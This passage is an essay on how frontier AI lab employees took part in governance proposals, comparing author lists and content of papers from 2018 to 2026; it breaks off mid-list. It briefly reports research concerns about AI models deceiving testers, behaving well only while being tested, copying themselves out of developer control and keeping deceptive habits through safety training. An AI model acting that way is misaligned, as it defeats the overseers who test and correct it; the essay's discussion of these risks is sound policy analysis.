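# Frontier-lab coauthorship of AI governance proposals after 2023

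## What it means for lab staff to coauthor a governance proposal

An AI governance proposal recommends what governments or companies should do about advanced AI. Academics and think-tank researchers write such proposals, and sometimes employees of frontier labs do too. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Their employees know things about the technology that outsiders do not, and they work for the companies that any new rules would bind.

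*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) argued for government regulation of the most capable models. Seven of its 24 authors listed a frontier lab as an affiliation: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind and one Microsoft. The authorship of the main documents since then is different. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) also called for binding oversight, but none of the 25 authors on the final version, published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, lists a frontier lab. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names 33 writers under the chair, also with no frontier-lab affiliations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all appear in that report as reviewers.

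This may not be the withdrawal it appears to be. The 2026 report summarises research and makes no policy recommendations, so it is a poor match for a proposal. A lab missing from an author list may also be named elsewhere in the same document, or in a different kind of document.

### Four ways to take part

Lab staff or their employers can take part in a governance proposal as authors, reviewers or individual signatories, or by issuing a document in the company's own name. These forms of participation bind people and companies very differently.

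Lab staff who coauthor a governance proposal vouch for having made a substantive contribution to it, but their coauthorship doesn't formally commit their lab to anything. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to have contributed substantially to the work, drafted or critically reviewed it, approved the final version, and agreed to answer for the accuracy and integrity of every part. AI policy papers with long author lists require much less. Anderljung and colleagues accepted detailed feedback, or participation in a workshop on the draft, as a contribution that could earn authorship. They added that inclusion did not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by anyone's employer.

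When lab staff coauthor a proposal, the lab has normally allowed its publication. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval before they publish. Allowing publication is weaker than endorsing the proposal, though a reader who sees the company's name under the title may not distinguish the two.

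When a company reviews a proposal, its name appears but its employees' names usually do not. Bengio and colleagues list 18 industry reviewers. The writers had full discretion over the content and took up reviewers' comments "where appropriate". An industry reviewer can correct errors and press objections, and can still truthfully say that it did not write the result. A reviewer list does not show what changes a company requested or whether they were made.

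A signatory usually endorses a whole text without writing any of it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The statement is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

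On 28 July 2026, lab employees published a letter asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all working at companies that build frontier models. A day later, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200, including senior executives. Strictly speaking, the signatures committed only the individuals who signed. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, which Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, rightly records as additional to the employees' signatures.

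Employees who want to keep their own views separate from their employer's tend to state the distinction themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, opened a September thread on extinction risk by saying that the views were his own, not the company's. A chief executive who signs a proposal has a harder time persuading readers of that distinction.

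Only a company document (a policy paper, letter or framework in the lab's own name) commits the lab to a position that others can hold it to. Such a document needs no named author and no agreement from academics. Some texts fall between a company document and a personal one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which Anthropic's chief executive published on a personal website in November 2026, proposes principles for AI legislation and describes what Anthropic had voluntarily done towards them. It carries one person's name, but few readers will take it for a private opinion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles, including outside evaluators with employee-like access to the labs.

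### Practice before 2023

Lab employees were writing governance papers well before 2023. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., February 2018) surveyed how criminals, states and others might use AI for attacks over the next five years or so. It asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to let the risk of misuse shape what they work on. Three of its 26 authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation: Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

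The paper grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, held under Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they heard but not say who said it. Seven people on the attendance list gave a frontier lab as an affiliation: two from OpenAI, three from DeepMind, one from Google and one from Microsoft Research. All the attendees received a draft. Clark and Amodei, the two from OpenAI, became authors, and the other five did not. Page, the third lab coauthor, had attended for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and had moved to OpenAI by the time the paper came out. So even in 2018 the author list was a poor guide to which labs had attended the workshop.

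By April 2020 Miles Brundage, the lead author, had also moved from Oxford to OpenAI. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked how outsiders could check AI developers' claims about the safety, security, fairness and privacy of their systems. Of the paper's 59 authors, ten listed OpenAI as their affiliation and five listed Google, together about a quarter of the total. Four of the Google authors were from Google Research and one was from Google Brain, which later merged with DeepMind. Without the Google Research staff, the share drops to 19 per cent. Another author, Jasmine Wang, did part of the work while at OpenAI but listed only McGill University and the research institute Mila, and so belongs in the separate count of former staff, advisers and contractors.

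Several of the ten recommendations applied directly to the labs. Under them, developers would run red-team exercises (deliberate attempts to make their own systems fail), share information about AI incidents, and try paying outsiders who found bias or safety flaws. The writing again began with a workshop, this time in San Francisco in April 2019. Specialists drafted the parts they knew, and the corresponding authors led the revisions. Brundage and colleagues conceded that, with so many people involved, it was difficult to ensure every author fully supported everything in the text.

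As the proposals moved closer to actual regulation, their disclaimers about endorsement widened, so a name on one implied less endorsement. In 2018 the disclaimer covered workshop participants. In 2020 it covered all authors except the five corresponding authors, two of them at OpenAI, who therefore did endorse the whole report. In 2023 it covered every author and every author's employer.

The lab share of authors rose over the same period, from 12 per cent in 2018 to 25 per cent in 2020 and 29 per cent in 2023. Three prominent papers are too few to establish a trend, and they are not independent. Four of the seven lab coauthors in 2023 had also worked on the 2020 paper: Brundage, Cullen O'Keefe and Gillian Hadfield, who already listed OpenAI as their affiliation, and Jade Leung, who then listed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Part of the rise comes from one circle of researchers moving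 into one company, and the share could fall just as easily if a handful of people left.

### What each side gained, and what it cost

The clearest benefit to outside researchers was learning what a lab could actually do. Regulators and auditors, for example, might want to know how much computation went into an AI system. In the 2020 paper, Brundage and colleagues explained why the published figures were not comparable. There was no standard method for calculating them, and projects mixed hardware and number formats and reused models that were already trained. They recommended that one or more labs account for a single project in great detail as a trial, but did not recommend requiring this of everyone, because it had costs and the measures of success were unclear.

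That could be sound engineering judgement, but it could also be what a company would prefer, and readers can't tell which from the text. This difficulty is inherent in coauthorship because the people best placed to say that a rule is unworkable are often the people it would inconvenience.

Inside knowledge matters more, and insiders are harder to replace, the further the labs are ahead of what the public can see. When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he expected to lose some information about the state of the art, but saw no large gap at the time between the capabilities inside the labs and those available to the public.

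Coauthorship also gave labs early influence. Ideas in a widely read paper can reach the people who write rules before a bill exists, and later papers without lab coauthors can pick them up. Bengio and colleagues, whose paper has no lab coauthors, cite *Frontier AI Regulation*, which has seven, when they argue that frontier systems should get the heaviest scrutiny. Coauthored proposals may have influenced the companies too. Brundage credits OpenAI's policy teams with starting its external red-teaming programme and driving its first system cards, the documents in which a lab describes a model's tests and risks. It is hard to say whether the 2020 recommendations caused any of this, since some of the same people worked on both.

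Academic partners give a company legitimacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how firms support university researchers because the public trusts independent work more than in-house work, while keeping some control over what gets studied. A firm can benefit without anyone distorting a finding, by backing honest researchers whose views already suit it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this effect "industrial selection". Their evidence comes mostly from research funding in tobacco, medicine, soft drinks and social media, so it applies to coauthored policy papers only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable, since whoever organizes a writing group also chooses whom to invite.

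Lab staff who coauthored proposals drew suspicion, and so did academics with company ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, for not disclosing the company ties of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. Counts of lab coauthors can miss such ties because they include only named authors who list a frontier lab on the document itself, which the Meta executive did not do.

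Disclosure does not remove the suspicion. Brundage thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry, given the money at stake, and had seen warnings about rapid progress dismissed as hype because they came from a company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic's support for regulation had led people to accuse it of hype and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit the company they regulate). Within days, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf objected largely to who was making the proposal, so better drafting cannot answer the objection.

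Employees also gave up some freedom to speak and publish. Brundage thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's policies on them, but he left partly because the constraints had become too much. Speaking without permission was also risky. In June 2024, The Hill reported, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter about confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns. Six of them withheld their names, which a coauthor cannot do and still lend a paper an affiliation.

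A company risks having its employees' words used against it. In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's refusal to let its technology be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) noted that the signatures could put pressure on both employers, which were then negotiating with the Pentagon. Similarly, if a lab's staff coauthor a paper that argues for licensing, a legislator can quote them when the lab's lobbyists oppose a licensing bill, whatever the paper's disclaimer says. This gives companies a motive to discourage coauthorship, but it doesn't show that any company has done so.

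### What would count as a decline

A decline in coauthorship could mean that lab staff coauthor fewer papers, make up a smaller share of authors, or have moved to other subjects. Evidence for one of these doesn't necessarily support the others.

Counting papers is the simplest test. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research on how computers process language, treats a paper as industry work if at least one author has an industry affiliation. By that rule, the papers of 2018, 2020 and 2023 each count as one. The rule is easy to apply, but a single industry employee on a list of 60 authors is enough to keep the total up. The total also needs to be compared with everyone else's output, since a steady number of lab papers is a shrinking share of a fast-growing field.

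Fractional authorship credits an institution with its share of a paper's authors. By this measure, the three papers count as 3/26, 15/59 and 7/24, or about 0.12, 0.25 and 0.29, which add up to two thirds of one paper instead of three. The figures depend on how multiple affiliations are counted. Hadfield listed OpenAI in 2023 alongside three academic institutions, and splitting that credit four ways lowers the lab share from 29 to 26 per cent. The shares also don't measure influence over the text. Lab staff made up a quarter of the authors in 2020 but two of the five corresponding authors. A share can fall because an author changes affiliation but keeps writing. Girish Sastry was an OpenAI author in 2020 and is listed as an independent among the writers of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

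A change of subject is the hardest to see because it depends on how governance is defined. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses the term broadly enough to include technical work on safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for such work than any of the major US universities it tracks. Most of the corporate research it reviews concerns how models perform, apart from any particular use. Only 4 per cent of the corporate papers, and 6 per cent of the academic ones, deal with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, or legal liability. Little of this research recommends laws. If lab staff turned from what governments should require to how developers should test their models, their output of governance research in this broad sense could hold steady or grow while their names disappeared from proposals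 for regulation.

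## The 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation

Later papers seem to have few lab coauthors mainly in comparison with *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Anderljung and colleagues released on 6 July 2023. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described it as the main existing paper proposing regulation of frontier AI. The lab coauthors had a larger role in it than their share of the author list suggests.

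### Who wrote it

The seven lab coauthors were Leung, O'Keefe, Brundage and Hadfield of OpenAI, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

Of the other 17 authors, four listed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford-based research non-profit, five listed other think tanks and non-profits, five listed universities, and two listed the law firm Akin Gump. The last, Sara Hooker, listed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which trains its own language models but is not usually counted among the frontier labs. Yonadav Shavit listed only Harvard but did the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI, according to a footnote. Counting these two borderline cases would raise the lab total to nine, or 38 per cent.

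No author came from Anthropic. It's hard to conclude much from this, because the acknowledgements thank Jack Clark, who had listed Anthropic as his affiliation on another governance paper six weeks earlier, and a footnote quotes Anthropic's chief executive on how much developers learn about a model only after releasing it.

According to the footnotes, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Leung and O'Keefe of OpenAI made the largest contribution, which included writing, research, convening the group and setting the paper's direction. Barnhart, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, helped set the direction and edited. Lab staff were therefore three of the six lead authors but only four of the other 18, so a head count understates their part in the writing. However, neither corresponding author, Anderljung or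 Korinek, worked at a lab.

OpenAI lists the paper as a "Publication" on its website, although it reprints the no-endorsement disclaimer beneath the abstract. Listing a paper is much weaker than adopting it as a company position, and the Center for a New American Security, another think tank with authors on the paper, lists it too. But OpenAI would hardly display its employees' proposals among its research if they embarrassed it, so it was at least comfortable having its name attached.

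### What it proposed

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks. Anderljung and colleagues counted such a model as "frontier" if it was highly capable and could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control. The definition does not require proof that a model is dangerous, which would come too late for several of the proposed rules, since they apply before anyone knows what the model can do.

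They gave three reasons why these models are hard to regulate:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, or test for everything. Some abilities have appeared quite suddenly as models grew. Others surfaced only after release, as when users found that telling a model to think step by step made it better at solving problems.
- **Deployment safety.** Users keep finding ways round the safeguards on a released model. Whether a request is harmful can also depend on circumstances the developer never sees, since the same skill at copywriting serves an office newsletter and a propaganda campaign.
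- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one was vastly cheaper, so far more people could misuse a model than could build one. Meta offered researchers access to its LLaMa model in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites.

If all this is right, rules for particular uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure, would bind organisations that a regulator can easily find but would not stop a criminal with a copied model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted regulation to begin while a model was still in development.

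"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three building blocks. The first was a process for setting safety standards that involved academics, ethicists and consumer representatives as well as developers. The second was visibility for regulators, through reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection. The third was a way to make companies comply. The mildest option was voluntary self-certification. A stricter one was a supervisory authority that could name offenders, fine them or shut them out of the market. The strictest was to require developers to hold a government licence.

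A licence could apply to releasing a model widely, as with new medicines, or to developing it, as with experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens. The case for licensing development was that thieves can take a model before its release, and that a company may use a model internally without ever selling it. But Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that imposing it on the AI systems of 2023 could be excessive.

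Under the proposed safety standards, developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it could be controlled, let outside experts test it, and decide whether and how to release it based on the risks they found. They would repeat the assessment as new information came in, perhaps with a lighter version every three months. A model with some severe risks but also safe uses might be offered only to customers whose identity the developer had checked. If a developer could not confidently reduce a severe risk, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

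The early steps were close to what the labs had already begun doing. Outside evaluators had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release, and OpenAI had published a risk assessment of GPT-4. Withholding or deleting a finished model would be a greater burden on the labs, as would avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next. Anderljung and colleagues suggested avoiding such jumps, but presented this as a practice that still needed development.

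"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" left open which developers would be regulated. It acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a law, and some of its authors preferred a definition based on whether a developer was trying to exceed existing capabilities. It suggested a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training as one simple option. It took no position on which agency should be in charge.

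Some of this caution probably comes from writing in a group of 24. On the day of publication, Whittlestone went further in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, giving a personal view that some form of licensing for frontier development would likely be needed. Six months later, in a Lawfare article dated 4 January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek called for action, probably led by a new federal regulator. They thought companies might have to show a regulator that their riskiest systems were acceptably safe. The article's stronger tone could be a response to OpenAI's board crisis and a presidential order on AI, but Whittlestone wrote before either event. This doesn't show that the lab coauthors softened the paper, since the lawyers and academics may well have had doubts of their own.

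### Two texts from May 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was the governance paper that Clark had signed for Anthropic. It covered one part of the July scheme, model testing, in much more detail, and lab staff made up a far larger share of its authors.

| Affiliation | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
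| Google DeepMind | 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 1 |
| No frontier lab | 8 | 17 |
| Total | 21 | 24 |
| Lab share | 62% | 29% |

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to assess whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and whether it is inclined to do so. They listed nine kinds of dangerous capability, including cyber-offence, deception, acquiring weapons and a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful ends itself. They also noted that passing such tests would not prove a model safe. For example, testers may fail to think of the relevant danger, and a model that recognises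 a test could behave well only while it lasts.

Shevlane and colleagues addressed most of their recommendations to developers, who should fund this research, set internal policies, give outsiders access to models, and delay or pause training when results looked bad. Policymakers could require external audits of highly capable models and include the tests in release regulations, making clear that models posing extreme risks should not be released. The paper also suggested that, in a mature system, a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator. On that point the paper, most of whose authors came from labs, was about as demanding as the July paper and much less hesitant than the July paper's passage on licensing.

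The May and July papers are not independent evidence of how willing labs were to coauthor governance proposals, because the 2023 author counts largely reflect the activity of one network. Seven people, including Leung and Ho, wrote for both papers. Four more of the July authors, three of them lab staff, commented on the May paper, so at least 11 of the 24 July authors had some part in it. Leung also helped organise a February 2023 workshop on dangerous capabilities, and Shevlane and colleagues credit its participants with useful discussions.

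Google DeepMind was more open about ownership than OpenAI would be in July. In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, posted on the company's website on 25 May, Shevlane (2023) called the model-testing paper "our latest paper" and named OpenAI and Anthropic among the coauthors' institutions. A company can more easily claim a paper on how to test models, because that is engineering work it wants to lead anyway. Even in 2023, then, labs supplied more of the authors for a paper aimed chiefly at developers than for one aimed chiefly at governments, though with only two papers the gap could be due to who happened to convene each group.

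The third text, the Statement on AI Risk, appeared on 30 May. More than 350 people signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories included the three labs' chief executives and executives from Microsoft, but the Center for AI Safety noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Two coauthors of the July paper also signed the statement. Horvitz signed as Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Hadfield signed with only Toronto affiliations, without the OpenAI link that appeared on the July paper five weeks later, so a count of lab participation based on the Center for AI Safety's list would miss that link.

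The chief executives committed themselves to very little by signing a single sentence about priorities. An open letter earlier that year had asked labs to pause the development of more powerful systems, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that many leading figures who hadn't signed that letter signed the statement, which didn't mention a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticised the letter for lacking technical detail, but the statement had none, so that can't have been his whole objection. The statement also made no specific demands, whereas the two papers that lab staff coauthored contained duties that a regulator could impose.

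### Why taking part was easy

In the spring of 2023, an OpenAI employee who argued for licensing was agreeing with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and legislators wanted to hear from the people who built it. On 16 May, Altman told a US Senate hearing that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for the development and release of models above a threshold of capabilities (The Washington Times, 2023). DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that he also suggested labelling and more global coordination.

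All of this closely anticipates the July paper, including the two stages at which a licence might apply. Anderljung and colleagues cite the hearing in a footnote to their passage on licensing. If anything, Altman was bolder than they were. He said he would form a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and to revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues, who included employees of his, named no agency and put conditions on licensing. On 22 May OpenAI went further still, calling for an international authority able to inspect the most advanced systems and restrict their deployment, as the law firm Pillsbury records.

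Politicians were welcoming. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman dined with dozens of US lawmakers on the eve of the hearing, and that several told CNBC they were impressed. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. In Britain, the government had already secured pledges from three leading labs to give it early access to new models, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience noted on the day the July paper came out. Later that month, the White House persuaded seven companies to make voluntary safety commitments.

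Joining a paper that called for regulation therefore carried little risk for a lab employee, and it matched what the company was telling governments. The coauthors in July also had no bill to judge, so they could support licensing in principle without yet settling the threshold, the agency or the penalties, which are what companies fight over. California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, did not come until 2024.

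On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an order requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure that Anderljung and colleagues had offered as an example. The match does not prove that the White House took the number from them, but it shows that ideas in a paper of this sort could be close to official policy within four months. That gave companies reason to want their people involved in such papers, and to be careful about what those people signed.

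### The charge that licensing favours incumbents

The sharpest attack on the paper came four days after publication, in Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard, of the AI research group fast.ai, pointed out that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors, but he did not base his argument on their motives.

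Howard argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. In his view, a rule that demands safe models therefore ends up keeping the public away from the models themselves. Ordinary people get a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while employees of a few companies keep the full version and can use it to build the next model faster, which widens the gap. Licensing adds a further barrier, because a newcomer needs permission before trying to match the leaders, and whoever controls the licensing board becomes extremely powerful. Howard thought that people who were shut out would try to steal the models or take over the institutions that held them, and that safety rules could therefore make society less safe.

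Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI, require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive systems, and leave development open. He argued that developing a model cannot itself be harmful, because a model does no harm until someone uses it. His main disagreement with Anderljung and colleagues was on this point. They held that waiting for a harmful use is too late if a thief can copy a model before release and use it beyond any regulator's reach. Howard agreed that models are easy to copy, but he thought this was why controls on development would fail without surveillance of everyone's computers.

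Some of the people whose work Howard criticized helped with his critique. His article began as a critical review of the draft; Leung and Anderljung agreed to the review and gave him the draft in advance. Howard thanks Shavit for helping to strengthen a critique of Shavit's own paper, and Clark also commented on the article. Their help does not answer the objection, but it counts against the idea that the authors were trying to get the proposal through without its critics noticing.

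Howard wrote that the paper fails to address the gap in power between those who hold the full model and everyone else. That criticism is fair about access inside the companies, but it would be wrong about concentration of power more widely. Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, and that regulators who depend on industry expertise may drift towards industry's views. They proposed subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, powers to intervene against abuses of market dominance, and support for wide access to low-risk systems. To limit industry influence over regulators, they suggested waiting periods before former regulators take industry jobs, and involving many interest groups in rule-making. Whittlestone accepted that it was reasonable for critics to call licensing anti-competitive, and suggested holding developers liable for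 some harms even when they had met every condition of their licence.

In a summary for GovAI, Anderljung and colleagues called suspicion of the lab coauthors "healthy". They added that frontier models would probably soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so the rules would apply only to a handful of rich companies and place little or no burden on anyone else. This is a good answer for a start-up that builds products on another company's model, but not for a company trying to start training frontier models, which is the sort of rival that OpenAI or Google would most like to see delayed. By January 2024 Anderljung and Korinek had conceded that the market for the most advanced systems might become more concentrated, and they again proposed subsidies and antitrust enforcement as the remedy.

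But the licence and the remedies are separate measures, and a legislature could pass the first without the others. Still, a licence would also have burdened the incumbents with outside testers who had real access, delays, and at worst a finished model that they could not sell. Whether protection from rivals would have outweighed these burdens depends on where the threshold was set and who granted the licences, two of the points that the 24 authors left unsettled.

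## The 2024 Science paper on managing extreme AI risks

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before political and business leaders met in Seoul for the second AI Safety Summit. The four-page paper argued that companies were racing to build AI systems that could match or outdo people at most mental work and act on their own, that nobody knew how to make such systems safe, and that governments were not preparing for them. None of its 25 authors is a lab coauthor. But 24 of them had already coauthored an earlier version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), seven months before, so the author list is much stronger evidence about the autumn of 2023 than about the spring of 2024.

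### The authors and their ties to the labs

Twenty-four of the 25 authors listed a university. The other, Ashwin Acharya, listed a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. By first affiliation, the University of California, Berkeley, had five authors, Toronto and Oxford four each, Tsinghua University in Beijing three, and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem two. Montréal, British Columbia, Freiburg, Cambridge, Princeton and the East China University of Political Science and Law had one each.

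In the acknowledgements, three authors disclosed ties to frontier labs. Jeff Clune of British Columbia advised Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined Google DeepMind after the group had written the manuscript, and Gillian Hadfield of Toronto was a senior policy adviser at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, the second author, had left Google in May 2023. None of the four listed a lab as an affiliation on the paper, so they belong in the separate count of former staff, advisers and contractors. Counting all four as lab coauthors would make the share 16 per cent, still well below the 29 per cent of July 2023.

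Dragan probably worked at Google DeepMind when the paper came out. The reference list includes a March 2024 paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities, which Dragan wrote with Toby Shevlane, Lewis Ho and others from the company. Counting by listed affiliation therefore gives zero lab authors, but counting by employer at publication would probably give one.

Hadfield is the only person who signed both this paper and the one Anderljung and colleagues released in July 2023. Hadfield listed OpenAI as an affiliation in July but only Canadian institutions in October. The disclosure gives the year the OpenAI role ended but not the month, so it is unclear whether the role had ended by October. Either way, Hadfield counts toward the lab total in July but not in October, even if Hadfield's opinions stayed the same.

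Some authors had business ties that a count of frontier labs does not include. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Pieter Abbeel was president and chief scientist of Covariant, a robotics company.

### An author list from October 2023

The first version came out on 24 October 2023, eight days before the first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England, according to *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Work on the text had begun by mid-September, ten weeks after the July paper, since Bengio and colleagues say they consulted several of the websites they cite on 15 September.

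Trevor Darrell of Berkeley joined the author list between October 2023 and May 2024, and no one was removed. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate, remained an author after his death in March 2024.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California on 7 February 2024, 15 weeks after the paper's first version, so opposition to the bill cannot explain why the original 24 authors included nobody from a lab. President Biden's order on AI (30 October 2023) and the OpenAI board crisis that November also came too late to explain this. At most, opposition to the bill could have discouraged lab staff from joining in the last three months before publication, but there is no sign that any of them tried to join or that the organisers wanted them.

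Whatever explains this paper's author list must already have applied by October 2023, less than 16 weeks after seven lab employees had put their names to a call for regulation. The labs could have changed their minds in that time, but that would be a fast change, and the author list alone is poor evidence for it because the organisers might have asked different people.

Two published dates could confuse this chronology. Oxford's repository record for Bengio and colleagues gives 9 September 2023 as the date *Science* accepted the paper. That cannot be right for the published text, which cites papers from April 2024 and a website its authors consulted on 1 May 2024. *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024), an announcement from the Vector Institute, the Toronto research institute to which five of the authors belong, dates the draft's appearance on a preprint site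 to November 2023. This probably refers to a revised preprint by the same 24 authors. Even a November date would make the list about three months older than the bill.

### What the organisers said about industry

Two coauthors presented the lack of industry participation as a merit. Stuart Russell of Berkeley told TIME in October 2023 that the group wanted to offer clear thinking on AI safety, "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". In an online discussion of Bengio and colleagues' paper, a coauthor posting as JanB, apparently Jan Brauner of Oxford, listed reasons it had been worth working on. The first was that leading academics from China and the West had written it "with no participation from industry".

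Brauner's view matters more than most because Brauner and Sören Mindermann appear to have run the project. They share credit for equal contributions at the end of the author list, and Oxford's press office named them as the contacts for interviews.

Neither Russell nor Brauner said whom the organisers had invited or whether anyone at a lab had declined. I am inferring that the organisers left lab staff out on purpose, but I would be surprised if that were wrong.

 

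Brauner's claim is too strong if taken literally, because coauthors held posts at Mobileye and Covariant, and Clune had an advisory role. It holds if "industry" means people signing as employees of a frontier lab.

The organisers may also have chosen authors for their eminence, which would have kept out most lab policy staff anyway. The University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* version, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, highlights Turing Award winners, Nobel laureates, the world's most-cited computer scientist and the writers of standard textbooks. Few of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who worked on the July paper would have fitted that description, although Eric Horvitz of Microsoft might have.

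Some of the authors were already working together. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) records that Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. This helps explain how an academic group with four members at Chinese universities came together, but it doesn't show that the author list grew out of the meeting.

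The organisers worked with lab employees on other papers. Bengio had coauthored the May 2023 paper on model evaluation, most of whose authors came from labs, and a July 2023 paper on international institutions with Ho and Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind and Miles Brundage of OpenAI. In January 2024, between the two versions of their own paper, Brauner and Mindermann coauthored a technical study with Anthropic staff on language models that keep deceptive habits through safety training. The organisers seem to have wanted independence for the Science paper in particular, in which they told governments what to do about the labs.

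Russell made the distinction more sharply in the May 2024 press release, saying that the paper called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". He was talking about who should write the rules, not who may write papers about them, but the statement would have sounded odd from a group that included OpenAI employees. His summary also simplifies the proposal. Until regulation was ready, Bengio and colleagues wanted companies to publish "if-then commitments", which are specific safety measures a company would take if its models reached specific dangerous capabilities. These commitments are voluntary codes written by industry, although Bengio and colleagues wanted independent experts to scrutinise them.

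### What the authors asked for

In its most concrete demand, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. According to the press release, only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety. The paper proposed spending the money on problems that making models more capable would not solve, such as a model's ability to fool the people checking it with false but convincing answers.

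Most of the other demands were for governments:

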